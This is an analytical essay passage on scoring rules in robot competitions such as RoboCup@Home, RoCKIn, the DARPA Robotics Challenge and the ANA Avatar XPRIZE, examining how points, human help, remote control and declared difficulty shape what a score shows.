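In a 2024 test called Hand me That, the robot had to work out which item a person wanted. A correct first answer was worth 400 points, a correct second answer 250, a correct third or fourth answer 100, and later answers nothing. A robot that went through five candidates in random order would average 170 points per item, if the referee let it continue. Asking one clarifying question lost the robot 100 points, compared with 150 for a wrong first answer, so robots had a reason to ask useful questions.

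### Human help

The league has to charge enough for human help that a robot does not earn points for what the person did.

In the General Purpose Service Robot test, an operator, usually the referee, gives the robot three spoken commands, which may require it to find people, recognise objects or fetch things. On the April 2024 score sheet, each command was worth 400 points. If the robot could not understand the operator, the team could ask for a custom operator, a speaker it chose, for a deduction of 50 points per command. Bypassing speech recognition, for example by typing the command, also lost the team 50 points. If a person carried out part of the task, referees deducted a percentage of the points, up to all 400.

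A robot that needed a typed command could therefore still earn 350 of the 400 points. Such a score was good evidence that the robot could carry out a command, but not that it could recognize a spoken one. In 2026, the deduction for bypassing speech recognition is still 50 points, but understanding the command is now a separate item worth 80, of which a robot that bypasses speech recognition keeps 30. The deduction now removes most of the points for understanding the command, whereas before it removed an eighth of the 400 points.

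The organisers have also tightened the rules for asking for help. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of rulebook*, a copy of the league's release notes, lists a 2024 change that required robots to show what they perceived before getting help. In Storing Groceries that year, a robot that had a person hand it an object lost 15 points if it had clearly indicated the object and 30 if it had not. A robot with a broken arm could therefore halve its penalty by showing that it had perceived the object.

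Under the 2026 rules, the robot has to say what help it needs, supervise the person and check the result. Anything a person completes for it scores zero unless the test's rules provide otherwise. In the kitchen test, a handover loses the robot 100 points while an ordinary pick earns 50, so a robot gains nothing by having a person pick up objects for it. It may still earn points for placing the object afterwards, which shows that it can place objects but not that it can pick them up.

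Robots are supposed to skip or postpone whatever they cannot do and carry on with the rest before asking for help. This makes sense for a household robot, since a person would rather have a half-cleared table than a robot waiting beside a full one. The rule also makes it acceptable to skip hard goals, whatever the team's reason.

### The mounted tray

The Toyota robots in the domestic league had only one arm, as Matamoros and colleagues point out, so carrying a tray was especially difficult for them. Teams in the open league avoided the problem by using mounted trays.

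The organisers inspect such containers before the contest but have not banned them. Instead, the 2024 and 2026 score sheets for the Restaurant test both offer a bonus of 200 points per order for using an "unattached tray", so a robot with a mounted tray no longer earns the points for carrying a loose one. The 2026 rules for tray delivery require the robot to put the items on the tray, pick it up and take it to the customer, though the barman will load the tray on request.

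A robot with a mounted tray and no working arm can still collect half the points in that test. Under the 2026 rules, it can earn 100 points for detecting a waving customer, 100 for reaching the table, 200 for taking the order, 100 for passing it to the barman and 100 for returning. Picking up the two items is worth another 200 points, and so is serving them, but the barman has to load the tray and the customer has to unload it. Each kind of help carries a penalty of 100 points per object, which cancels those 400 points. The robot therefore scores 600 points for each of the two orders, or 1,200 of the test's 2,400.

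The 1,200 points are good evidence of navigation, speech and finding customers, which the test was designed to include. But someone who sees only the total could easily assume the robot also has some skill at handling objects.

The team also can't count on finishing the run. From the second request for help onwards, the referee may stop a robot that keeps asking without showing any autonomous action. The rulebook's example is a robot that asks a person to hand it an object and later asks them to put it down. The restaurant robot does something similar but drives between the requests, so a strict referee might end its run at the first table and a lenient one might let it collect all 1,200 points.

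### Commands that a team cannot rehearse

A team that knows a test in advance can program one routine for it and practise until it works. Success then shows that the robot can repeat the routine, but not that it could do a slightly different job. The General Purpose Service Robot test is meant to make such preparation less useful, so the organisers generate the commands by computer and do not reveal them to the teams beforehand.

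In 2026 a language model also rewords each command. For example, "get a coke from the kitchen" might become "go to the kitchen, find a coke and bring it back". Matamoros and colleagues found in 2018 that many teams still relied on spotting keywords and matching fixed sentence patterns, especially in simple tests. Rewording makes these methods less reliable. The robot can ask for a simpler version of the command, but it loses 30 points each time.

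Teams can still prepare by practising on as many commands as they like from the public command generator. This is less of a worry than a memorised routine, because a robot that can carry out most of the generator's commands has fairly broad abilities, even if it would struggle with commands the generator never produces.

A team could also try to get around the random draw by restarting after a difficult set of commands in the hope of an easier one. The 2026 rules allow one restart per attempt, cancel the points earned before it and rule it out once the robot has scored 40 points. Understanding a single command is normally enough to pass that limit.

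Other rules make it harder to prepare for a particular room. Organisers may move furniture slightly between tests, and they keep the location of the Restaurant test secret until it begins. The tests also change from year to year, so a team that builds a special device for one test may find that test gone the next year. According to Ecosyste.ms, in 2025 the organisers removed a breakfast test and one in which robots looked for guests breaking house rules, and added a test called Give Me A Hand. The 2026 programme includes folding laundry.

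The organisers sometimes allow rehearsal so that weaker teams can take part. The 2026 rulebook names four objects available worldwide, including a Red Bull can and a solved Rubik's cube, so that teams can train with them at home. In the kitchen test, a robot may tidy two such objects from a side table instead of two less predictable ones from the dining table. A robot that does this loses 20 points for each pick and 20 for each placement, so an ordinary object that would have earned 90 points earns 50. A robot that would otherwise move nothing still gains points by taking the easier option.

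### Points for understanding and planning

The General Purpose Service Robot test also shows how much the division of points can change what a score means. The robot receives three commands in both the 2024 and 2026 tests. In April 2024, all 1,200 main-goal points were for carrying them out. In 2026, the robot can earn 80 points for understanding each command, 100 for showing that it has generated a plan and 250 for carrying it out, so execution accounts for 750 of the 1,290 points across the three commands.

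The table below compares four possible runs on the two sheets, assuming the robot receives no help, earns no bonuses and gets no partial credit for unfinished commands.

| What the robot does | April 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands and plans all three commands, carries out none | 0 | 540 |
| Understands, plans and carries out one command, fails to understand the others | 400 | 430 |
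| Understands and plans all three, carries out one | 400 | 790 |
| Understands, plans and carries out all three | 1,200 | 1,290 |

Under the 2026 rules, a robot can therefore earn 42% of the main-goal points without carrying out any command. It would score 110 points more than a robot that fetched the coke but misunderstood the other two requests. Under the 2024 rules, it would have scored 400 points less than that robot.

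This only works if the robot takes all three commands at once, which the rules allow. If it takes them one at a time, it has to complete each task before returning for the next command, so a robot that could not carry out the first task would remain at 180 points.

The 2026 rules for the test do not require a team to carry anything out to earn the 540 points. The 2024 rulebook, *Rules & Regulations on the organization of the competition* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2024), included a general condition that a team had to accomplish a task's main objective in order to score. It is unclear how strictly referees applied this, because many of the 2024 score sheets also listed small rewards for partial steps, such as 15 points for driving to a table. The 2026 rulebook has no equivalent condition.

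There is a good case for rewarding understanding separately from execution. On the 2024 sheet, a robot could score zero because it misheard the command or because it understood everything and dropped the coke. The 2026 sheet separates these failures, so a team with 240 points for understanding and none for execution knows to work on the robot's movements rather than its hearing.

The plan is harder to justify as an achievement in its own right. The rules do not specify what it must contain or whether the robot must be able to carry it out. They also allow robots to use online services, so a robot could send the command to a language model and display the answer. It could display a plan to open the fridge and lift out a bottle without being able to do either.

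The separate items are useful to anyone who can see them, but teams are ranked by their total, and the 540 points are too generous for a test whose stated main goal is to execute three commands. The organisers could keep the diagnostic benefit by recording a correct plan but awarding its points only when the robot completes the first physical step. A robot that understood everything and then failed completely would still get 240 points for understanding.

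These figures come from two versions of the rules. Ecosyste.ms records another change to the test later in 2024, after feedback from the German Open, so teams at that year's world championship may have competed under different values. Rügemer (2025), in *RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook*, announced a final version of the 2026 rules in December but allowed for later score updates. The version used here dates from 25 January.

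### Fewer points for doing the same thing again

The rule writers also discussed how few points a robot could gain by picking things up. On 18 March 2025, LeroyR (2025), in *[GO Feedback] Score for manipulation items feel too low*, compared the receptionist test with Storing Groceries on the league's public rules forum. The two tests had similar maximum scores, but a team that picked up and placed one object finished only 100 points ahead of a team that did no manipulation. LeroyR suggested awarding fewer points for repetition, as the organisers were already doing in an advanced version of the General Purpose Service Robot test, which would let fast and reliable robots continue to score.

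The 2026 kitchen test instead gives a one-off bonus of 100 points for a robot's first successful pick, which the rulebook says is meant to encourage manipulation. With the bonus, picking and placing the first ordinary object is worth 190 points, and each later one is worth 90. This gives teams without a working gripper more reason to build one, but has little effect on which object a team that already has one tries next.

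In the 2026 final, where robots look for problems around the apartment and solve them, the organisers reduce the reward for repetition. The first problem solved in a category earns 650 points, the second 350 and each later one 150. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time at putting rubbish in the bin and has already done so twice. Trying a third piece would earn it 120 points on average. Opening the apartment door earns 600, so if both jobs take the same time, the door is the better choice when the robot's chance of opening it is above 20%. Without the reduction, a third piece of rubbish would earn 520 points on average, and the door would be the better choice only above about 87%.

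This reduction could do more than a larger prize to encourage teams to attempt hard goals, because they can no longer skip those goals and earn unlimited easy points instead. It does not help a robot that has no chance of opening the door. It also penalises a robot that does one useful job very reliably, which a household might value more than occasional success at several.

### What a referee may call an attempt

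The fair-play section of both the 2024 and 2026 rules also forbids exploiting the rules and gives the example of a team "not attempting to solve the task but trying to score". A team that breaks fair play is disqualified from the run and loses 500 points. This appears to cover a team whose robot collects the 540 points for understanding and planning when the team never meant it to carry out a command.

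The rule is much harder to apply to a robot that stops after announcing its plan, since the referee can't tell whether its motors failed or its team programmed it to stop. Selective skipping is similarly hard to judge, because a robot that clears the table but leaves the milk unopened is following the advice to continue with what it can do, even if its team chose the goals only for their points.

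The 2024 RoboCup@Home rules by Hart and colleagues included a separate penalty for "faking robots". A team lost 250 points if its robot started a test, solved none of its parts and was obviously not trying to. The referees and the committee member monitoring the test decided whether this had happened. Without this rule, a team with a broken robot could have avoided the penalty for not attending by pushing the robot to the starting line. The league's documents were inconsistent that year about the penalty for not attending, which was 250 points in the organisation rules and 500 on the score sheets.

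In 2026, a team that fails to appear loses 500 points unless it gave at least an hour's notice. The list of special penalties no longer includes faking. A robot that is making no progress and clearly not trying to make any counts as inactive, and the referee must have it removed after 30 seconds. Once per test, the robot may request up to three minutes for a slow process. A team whose robot doesn't work can therefore turn up, let it stand still for 30 seconds and avoid the 500-point penalty, unless the referee decides the team has broken fair play.

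Neither rulebook defines an attempt in general, although the 2024 release notes mention small rewards for attempting tasks. The score sheets give points for early steps. In 2026, a robot gets 15 points for reaching the table in the kitchen test and 15 for reaching the laundry area. Referees can easily check these steps, but a robot that reaches the laundry area and stops has shown only that it can drive there.

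One rule in the kitchen test does let a referee give credit for a failed grasp. A robot can show that it has recognised an object by pointing at it, displaying it on a screen or trying to pick it up. Recognition is worth 10 points, so a robot that reaches for the right cup and misses can still earn them. The reach would also be good evidence of a genuine attempt at picking, but the sheet has no item for that.

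Much therefore depends on the referee, who belongs to the technical committee or works with people from the competing teams. Teams must supply referees or assistants and lose 250 points if theirs do not appear on time. Once the referee and team sign the score sheet, the committee's decision is final. The 2026 sheets have columns for up to three tries at a test and a line for how long each run lasted, but no box for a goal that the robot attempted but did not achieve. For the final, referees must also write down each problem's category, item and location, and whether the robot stated the problem. Those notes could show that a robot found a problem it never solved, but not whether it tried to solve it.

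## RoCKIn and later European contests: logs, declared goals and outside judges

The European project RoCKIn (Robot Competitions Kick Innovation in Cognitive Systems and Robotics) aimed to record much more of each run than RoboCup@Home's score sheets do. Its organisers, several of whom had long experience of RoboCup, held contests in Toulouse in 2014, with ten teams, and in Lisbon in 2015, with twelve. Both contests had a league for household robots and one for factory robots.

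RoCKIn's organisers wanted contest runs to come close to scientific experiments, as Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues explain in *Competitions for Benchmarking* (2015). They published the arena's layout in detail, including the furniture and plants, so that others could recreate the conditions and check the results. Each team could repeat every test at least three times, because a single success might be luck.

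### Whole tasks and single abilities

RoCKIn used task benchmarks, in which the robot did a whole job such as receiving visitors, and functionality benchmarks, which tested one ability and involved the rest of the robot as little as possible. Lima, Nardi and colleagues (2016), in *RoCKIn and the European Robotics League*, give grasping as an example. If a robot has to drive to a table, find an object and pick it up, its success depends partly on where it parked and how well it saw the object. If the organisers put the robot in the right place and tell it exactly where the object is, the result depends almost entirely on its grasp. Testing an ability separately avoids the problem with RoboCup@Home's phase scoring, where a robot could lose credit for one ability because another had failed.

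In the speech test, the robots heard the same commands, some from audio files and some from a person speaking through a loudspeaker. The organisers scored the action separately from its details, such as which object or room the speaker meant. In the first run, the best robot identified 76% of the actions correctly but only 28% of the details. A robot with those scores would often identify a command to fetch something but not the object it had to fetch. In a household task, a referee might have seen only that it brought the wrong object.

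A team can skip such a test altogether, though it can't pass over a hard part for an easier one. Only four of the seven household teams in Toulouse appear in the object recognition results. Amigoni and colleagues say that some teams made fewer runs than they were allowed, because their robots failed or because they chose to skip runs.

Good separate abilities don't guarantee that a robot can combine them, which is why RoCKIn kept the whole tasks too. To work out how much each ability contributed to a task, the project proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In this case the players are abilities:

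Φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*ν*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *ν*(*C*)]

Here Φᵢ is the contribution of ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities, and the sum covers all *n*! orders in which one could add them to a robot. *C* is the set of abilities added before *i*, and *ν* is the task score of a robot with the abilities in the brackets.

Suppose a robot scores 20 with navigation alone, 0 with grasping alone and 100 with both. Navigation adds 20 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 60. Grasping adds 0 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its value is 40. But a contest only shows the complete robot's score, so someone would have to switch abilities off or estimate the missing scores from other tests.

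### Fetching a cup for Granny Annie

The household league was built around an imaginary client called Granny Annie, an elderly woman who tires easily. In one task she calls the robot from her tablet, then asks it aloud to operate devices such as lamps or shutters and to fetch her belongings. Iocchi, Kraetzschmar and colleagues, in *RoCKIn@Home*, list what the referees looked for:

- **Achievements:** entering the room where Annie is waiting, understanding her commands, operating the right devices, finding the right objects and bringing them to her.
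- **Penalised behaviours:** bumping into furniture, dropping an object and ceasing to work.
- **Disqualifying behaviours:** hitting Annie or anyone else, damaging the objects it has to handle and damaging the arena.

The referees ranked robots by class rather than by total points. A robot's number of achievements determined its class, and any robot in a higher class beat every robot in a lower one. Within a class, the robot with fewer penalties ranked higher, and ties went to the faster robot. A disqualified robot went into class 0.

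Suppose Annie asks four robots to switch on a lamp and fetch a cup, and each robot switches on the lamp and finds the cup.

| What happens next | Achievements | Penalties | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps into furniture twice, then brings the cup | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Returns without reaching for the cup | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks up the cup and drops it | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Brings the cup but hits Annie | Class 0 | – | 4 |

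A robot that completes the task ranks above one that completes only part of it, regardless of penalties, unless it is disqualified. This prevents a team from winning by doing the easy parts neatly. But a robot that makes a genuine attempt to pick up a cup and drops it can rank below one that never reached for it, so a team that expects its robot to drop the cup does better not to try.

How much this matters depends on how the organisers combine runs. In 2014 each household team had up to five runs at a task and only the best counted, so, as under RoboCup@Home's 2026 rules, a dropped cup didn't lower the team's score if another run went better. Lima (2017), in *The RoCKIn Project*, says that the scoring averaged several runs to reward consistency, which may describe the 2015 contest. Averaging shows a robot's reliability better, but every failed attempt then counts against the team.

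The rules let teams bypass the lamp's switch by having the robot operate devices over the apartment's wireless network instead of with its arm. The achievement therefore shows that the robot operated the right lamp, but not that it can press a switch.

Another task made it harder to earn points by luck. The organisers changed a few things in the apartment, and the robot had to find the changes and then move one of the changed objects to a piece of furniture. It received credit for the move only if it had already reported the object and the furniture correctly.

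### The robot's record and the organisers' record

For each run of the Granny Annie task, the organisers wanted the robot to save the audio it picked up, the command it derived, its sensor data, its estimated position and the results of its attempts to carry out Annie's commands. Their own infrared cameras tracked markers on the robot to record its actual position. RoCKIn's *Benchmarking* describes how the organisers compared the robot's data with these measurements and with what had happened, such as the command Annie had given.

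Together, the two records could often show whether a robot had tried a goal and failed or never tried it. If the log shows that the robot never started its grasping program, it did not try to pick up the cup. If the program started but the arm stayed still, something probably broke. However, a team could start the grasping program with the hand a metre away from the cup, and the log would still show that the program ran. Cameras tracking markers on the robot's wrist would reveal this, because they don't depend on the team's software.

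A team can also supply a log that is honest but wrong. Saffiotti and van der Zant, who attended the contests as outside experts, report in *Foreword* that robots almost never noticed when they failed to grasp an object or put it down badly, and carried on until the whole task failed. Such a robot's log might record a delivery when its hand was empty. The two experts also very often heard team members say they did not know why their robot was doing something. Readers of AI agents' transcripts need similar caution.

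The organisers could not fully automate the check either. Amigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the referees' computer system could not detect whether a robot had hit something or grasped an object correctly, so a person still had to watch for both. Lima reports a suggestion that robots label their data with the goal of each action and their estimated progress towards it. This would have come closer to recording attempts, although the team's own software would have written those labels too.

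Recording also took a lot of effort. Logging was mandatory in principle, though the organisers allowed some flexibility in 2014, and Amigoni and colleagues call the process "rather invasive". They obtained complete data from only 52 of 76 runs. The share of runs with complete data rose from 43% on the first day to 91% on the last, so teams evidently learned to record it. Twenty runs had no data, including seven in which the robot failed to start, so logs were missing for some of the runs that most needed explaining.

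The European Robotics League adopted RoCKIn's approach in 2016 and held its tests in several places. Teams had to enter at least two tournaments a year, in certified laboratories or at larger events, and only their two best results counted. This made it harder to do well with a robot that worked in only one apartment, although a team that entered more than two tournaments could still discard its worst results. The contents list of euRobotics' *ERL Professional 2020 Updated* (2020) still includes sections on measuring equipment in the arena and on the robots, and on the format of data files.

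### Ten robots and a motion-capture system

In *Synthetical Benchmarking of Service Robots*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2015) describe a separate contest at RoboCup 2015 that was also based on motion capture. They argue that most contests record only whether a robot completed an action, not how accurately. Ten teams entered wheeled robots whose bases had to cost less than 1,600 US dollars.

In the first test, each robot drove in a straight line and turned on the spot, using only the measured rotation of its wheels to judge its movement. It repeated this with loads of 10 and 20 kilograms. All ten teams completed the test, but the cameras showed large differences between them that a checklist would have missed.

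| Load | Average distance error | Smallest distance error | Average turning error | Smallest turning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 3.7 mm per metre | 0.5 mm | 7.18° per full turn | 0.35° |
| 10 kg | 4.96 mm | 0.25 mm | 7.97° | 0.47° |
| 20 kg | 9.88 mm | 0.25 mm | 8.31° | 0.42° |

The turning errors matter most in practice. If a robot carrying 20 kilograms makes a full turn with the average error and then drives five metres, it ends up about 73 centimetres to one side, compared with less than 4 centimetres for the smallest error. The robot with the average error might need much more help from its other sensors to find a table, even though both would get the same tick for turning.

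In the later tests, the robots could use more sensors and had to visit seven points in a set order while avoiding obstacles. The evaluator measured how far from each point the robots stopped, and collisions lowered a team's score. Teams could earn a bonus if their robot drove through an arch with a hanging bar, whose height the referee changed before each test. Four passes succeeded, all by the three teams with both a laser scanner and a Kinect depth camera. Seven other teams had only one of these sensors.

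The published results do not show whether those seven teams tried. A robot with a flat laser scan may be unable to detect a bar above it, so its team would have had good reason to avoid the arch. The cameras did record each robot's path, so someone with those recordings could see which robots drove up to an arch and estimate an attempt rate, which a list of successful passes can't provide. The path alone would not show why a robot stayed away.

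Better measurement does not remove the incentive to chase points. Cheng and colleagues warn that teams pursuing a high rank may exploit weaknesses in the rules. Their contest measured accuracy but not time, so a team could exploit this by making its robot drive very slowly.

### Declaring the difficulty before the run

RoCKIn's records help explain a run afterwards, and a more recent European contest also asked teams to commit themselves beforehand. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, held in Nancy in November 2024 with fifteen robots in industrial, service and outdoor leagues. Teams competed against each other but earned extra points for using another team's modules, the organisers' term for software, hardware or data.

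Each task consists of milestones, such as reaching a room or opening a dishwasher. Before every run, a team tells the referees how difficult a version it will attempt. It may ask for an easier destination, which lowers the score for the whole task, or choose an easier method for a milestone, such as steering the robot by remote control. If the robot completes the milestone with the team's own modules, it scores

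*MS* = *l* × (*b* × (1 + *q*/50) − *p*)

where *b* is the milestone's base score, *l* is a factor between 0 and 1 for the declared method, *q* is a subjective mark from 0 to 10, and *p* is the penalty for undesirable behaviour such as collisions. An outside referee, ideally someone who is not a robotics expert, gives the subjective mark for qualities such as fluency and clarity of intent. If the robot uses another team's module, the result is multiplied by 10. If it does not complete the milestone, it scores 0.

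The score for the task is then

*S* = *T* × Σ (1 − *r*ₙ) × max(0, *MS*ₙ)

where *T* is the factor for the declared version of the task, *MS*ₙ is the score for milestone *n*, and the sum covers all the milestones. The royalty *r*ₙ is the share of the points that goes to the teams whose modules the robot used, averaged over those modules. It is 0 if the robot used none. In Nancy every module had a royalty of 0.25.

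One of the event's example commands was to take a can of Pringles from a cabinet in one kitchen and give it to a person in another kitchen. Suppose the team uses only its own modules and asks for an easier location than the cabinet, which gives *T* = 0.8. All the values in this run are invented.

| Milestone | Declared method | *l* | *b* | *q* | *p* | Completed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
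| Reach the can | Autonomous | 1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | Yes | 100 |
| Pick it up | Remote control | 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 120 |
| Give it to the person | Autonomous | 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | No | 0 |

The task score is 0.8 × (100 + 120 + 0) = 176, and the team's declarations make it much easier to interpret. The 120 points for picking up the can are not evidence that the robot can grasp on its own, and everyone knew before the run that it would not try to. The team had also declared that the robot would hand over the can autonomously, so if it stops halfway, it is clear that the team had not planned to use remote control.

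The team loses no points by trying the handover. The robot bumped into something on the way, but the penalty has no effect because an incomplete milestone scores 0 anyway. In this respect the scheme is better for genuine attempts than RoCKIn's ranking, which put the robot that dropped the cup below the one that left it alone. The drawback is that a robot that fails the milestone loses no points for crashing into furniture.

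The largest number in the formula is for using another team's module. If the robot had used another team's map to reach the can, that milestone would have scored 1,000 instead of 100, with 750 going to the team and 250 to the map's developers. The team's task score would have risen from 176 to 696, even though the robot had done exactly the same things in the kitchen. A total from this contest therefore depends much more on whether a team borrowed modules than on how well its robot performed.

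### What happened in Nancy

The bonus encouraged sharing. Teams had uploaded 90 modules before the event, and by the end borrowing had linked teams in all three leagues. They preferred data such as maps and furniture models, and software for vision and speech, over the controllers that move a robot's joints. Controllers are harder to transfer between robots but earned the same bonus, so teams had an incentive to choose what was easy to borrow.

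Teams declared which modules they had used. Referees and a technical committee oversaw the claims, but Serra and colleagues say the system relied on trust and was difficult to audit. Since a borrowed module multiplied a team's own points by 7.5 after royalties, a false claim could have raised a score far more than improving the robot, though they report no such case. In a survey after the event, most teams supported requiring proof. Requiring it would take more time per team, and many had already complained that they had too little.

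The outside judges had much less influence. The subjective mark could raise the base score by at most 20%, so with no penalties, a robot that completed a milestone and received a mark of 0 still got five-sixths of the maximum. A judge who suspected that a robot wasn't genuinely attempting the task could therefore do little to lower its score. The low weight also limited the effect of inconsistent judging. If one judge gave a 4 and another an 8 for the same 100-point milestone, the scores would be 108 and 116.

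RoCKIn tried to avoid subjective evaluation because it makes results harder to reproduce, although Lima later listed a better balance between human judgement and objective measures as an idea for future contests. The teams in Nancy rated subjective scoring as moderately useful. In the industrial league, most completed milestones received high subjective marks, but the referees noted that teams may have tailored their solutions to a task board they could use beforehand. Someone without technical knowledge may notice that a robot is clumsy but can hardly tell whether a smooth one would cope with a different board.

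The declared levels were popular with the teams, but they may have encouraged some to choose easier levels than they could have attempted. Suppose a robot can pick up a can autonomously in 40% of its tries and by remote control in 90%, but remote control earns half the points. In a single run, remote control earns an average of 45% of the full score and autonomy earns 40%. The team is therefore better off declaring remote control, even though its robot could reasonably try the task autonomously.

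The service and outdoor leagues counted the best of three attempts, which changes the expected scores. A team that makes three autonomous attempts gets 78% of the full score on average, compared with 50% for three by remote control. The best plan is to use remote control until it succeeds once and then use any remaining attempts for autonomy, which averages just over 80%. Once remote control has worked, a failed autonomous attempt doesn't lower the score, even for a robot that succeeds autonomously only 5% of the time. Allowing several attempts can therefore get teams to try the harder version, provided they have time to use them.

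Robots in the service league rarely handled objects autonomously, and several teams relied on remote control or human help. Serra and colleagues concede that the scoring may sometimes have favoured remote control, which some teams complained about. It is hard to say how many robots could have managed on their own, since they struggled most with manipulation. The researchers suggest a separate league or separate scoring for remote control. Publishing the declared level of every attempt, including discarded ones, would also help, because a team whose best score came from remote control may also have made autonomous attempts that the score doesn't reflect.

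## The DARPA Robotics Challenge and humanoid races: unusual bodies and human operators

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up the DARPA Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident because it wanted robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. Remote control had been an easier way to complete a milestone in Nancy, but every robot in the DARPA challenge had human operators. There, the robots' bodies could look like a trick instead.

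At the finals in California in June 2015, each team's robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. Each task earned one point, and ties went to the faster team. The winner was DRC-Hubo, built by a team from KAIST in South Korea, which completed all eight tasks in about 44 minutes. It had arms, legs and a head like other humanoids, but it also had wheels, and on flat ground it knelt and rolled.

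### Was it fair to roll?

DARPA did not require a humanoid body, and *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge as a source of legged, wheeled and tracked robots. None of the eight points was for walking across a flat floor. Anyone who had come to see humanoids walk could easily have felt cheated, but a robot that drives to a valve in a damaged power station and closes it has done what the owner needed.

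There was also a good engineering reason not to walk, since a kneeling robot on wheels is much harder to knock over than a walking one. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes later trials in which a NASA humanoid practised dealing with improvised bombs. Its developers report 33 timed runs, all from after they had got the job down to less than an hour. The robot failed in 14 of those runs (42%), ten times because it fell and four times because it got into a walking position from which it could not recover.

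KAIST's team seems to have given up some speed for stability by using wheels. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an analysis by a German team that competed against KAIST in the finals, found that KAIST was fastest in five tasks but took longest on locomotion, because DRC-Hubo had to keep switching between standing and kneeling.

DRC-Hubo's eight points are, however, a poor measure of progress in two-legged walking, because the robot could roll on the contest's flat ground. A real disaster site may have hoses, broken tiles and rubble, where it might not be able to roll. DRC-Hubo still had to use its legs on the stairs, but one staircase is weak evidence that it could walk for half an hour through a wrecked building.

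Even so, the wheels look more like a fair solution than a way around the task. Like Suits's traveller Smith, DARPA cared about arriving, not about the route. The door and valve tasks were meant to test whether a robot could reach the object and operate it, and DRC-Hubo did both. The wheels were surprising because of what spectators expected of a humanoid, but those expectations weren't part of the scoring. KAIST might have built a different robot if DARPA had offered points for walking on flat ground, but that alone can't show that the team was gaming the scoring, because nearly every engineer designs for the scoring to some extent.

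NimbRo's robot, Momaro, looked even less human, with four legs ending in wheels. It completed seven tasks in 34 minutes, while the next-fastest team with seven points took 48. It ranked below DRC-Hubo despite being ten minutes faster, because it had no point for the stairs. The team explains that it ran short of development time and that the robot got entangled in debris during its second run.

### Operators with a poor connection

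Momaro's 34-minute time also depended on its operators. *NimbRo Rescue* describes separate operators for driving the robot, controlling its arms through a virtual-reality headset and monitoring the system. Each practised on a specialised interface, and the team trained substitutes for the central jobs in case someone fell ill. With less practised operators, the same robot would probably have been slower.

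DARPA made remote control inconvenient rather than trying to work out how much of each task the robot had done by itself. Once a robot was indoors, its operators had a slow connection that was always available and a fast one, suitable for camera images, that could cut out for up to half a minute at a time.

Suppose an operator needs 20 new images to guide a robot's hand as it turns a valve. If each image takes 30 seconds to arrive, the operator spends ten minutes of the hour waiting. If the robot can find and turn the valve after a single instruction, the operator may need only two images, one before and one after, and waits one minute. The poor connection therefore gives more autonomous robots an advantage without a referee having to judge how autonomous they are.

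However, it does so only through the time limit. A team that guides every movement gets the same point for the valve as a team whose robot does most of the work, provided it finishes within the hour. DRC-Hubo's eight points show that the robot and its operators could do the eight tasks together over a bad connection, which is what a rescue service would want to know, but not how many the robot could have done if the connection had failed completely.

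### The ANA Avatar XPRIZE

In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, remote operation was the task itself. The organisers wanted robots through which a person could see, touch, work and talk in a distant place. Seventeen teams competed for 8 million dollars at the finals in Long Beach in November 2022. Schwarz and colleagues, whose NimbRo team won, describe the scoring in detail.

The operator was a judge, and the team learned who it was only an hour before the run. The team had 45 minutes to train the judge and could not touch the robot or speak to the judge once the run began. The judge then had up to 25 minutes for ten tasks, including flipping a power switch, choosing a canister by its weight, unscrewing a bolt with a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch.

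Each completed task earned one point, and the judges could award up to five more for the experience. One judge operated the robot and a second met it in the arena. Each gave up to one point for feeling that the operator was present in the arena and up to one for being able to see and hear the other clearly. The operator could give up to one more if the system was easy and comfortable to use. The better of a team's scores from the two competition days counted, and time broke ties.

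NimbRo and Pollen Robotics both scored 15 out of 15, and NimbRo won because it took 5 minutes 50 seconds, against Pollen's 10 minutes 50 seconds. The judges' points had less effect on the ranking than their number suggests. The 12 teams in the final table completed between five and ten tasks, but the judges gave them all between 3.5 and 5 points, and no team finished ahead of one that had completed more tasks. The judges' points did separate teams that had used all their time and completed the same number of tasks. For example, i-Botics and UNIST both completed nine, and i-Botics finished ahead because the judges gave it half a point more.

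The organisers did not let teams skip tasks, which makes a team's total easier to interpret than in RoboCup@Home. Three teams completed eight tasks, so they must have stopped at the ninth, the drill. The rule had the same drawback as RoboCup@Home's fixed phases, because nobody learned whether those teams' robots could have picked out the rough stone that came next.

Using a stranger as the operator also removed much of the doubt about whether to credit the system or the operator. A team could not win with a pilot who had practised for a year, so a good result was evidence that the system was easy to learn. The operator still affected the results. NimbRo's first competition run took 8 minutes 15 seconds. On the second day the team raised the robot's top speed and, since it already had a comfortable lead, told the operator to take more risks. The time fell by almost two and a half minutes,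 but the total time is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the robot and how much from the instruction.

The winning robot in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE moved on wheels. Team SNU's robot was fully humanoid in shape, but the team also put it on a wheeled base because this was faster and safer. The organisers were testing whether a person could act at a distance, so neither team avoided anything the contest was meant to measure by using wheels. Falling was also still a risk for two-legged robots. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing*, warned that when these robots are remotely operated, they tend to hit obstacles the operator can't see, and that a person has to rescue them after a loss of control.

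### A race in which wheels were forbidden

The first Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, was meant to test movement on two legs, so it had a rule that would have been a problem for DRC-Hubo. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025) announced that robots had to look humanoid and walk or run on two legs, and that wheeled designs could not enter.

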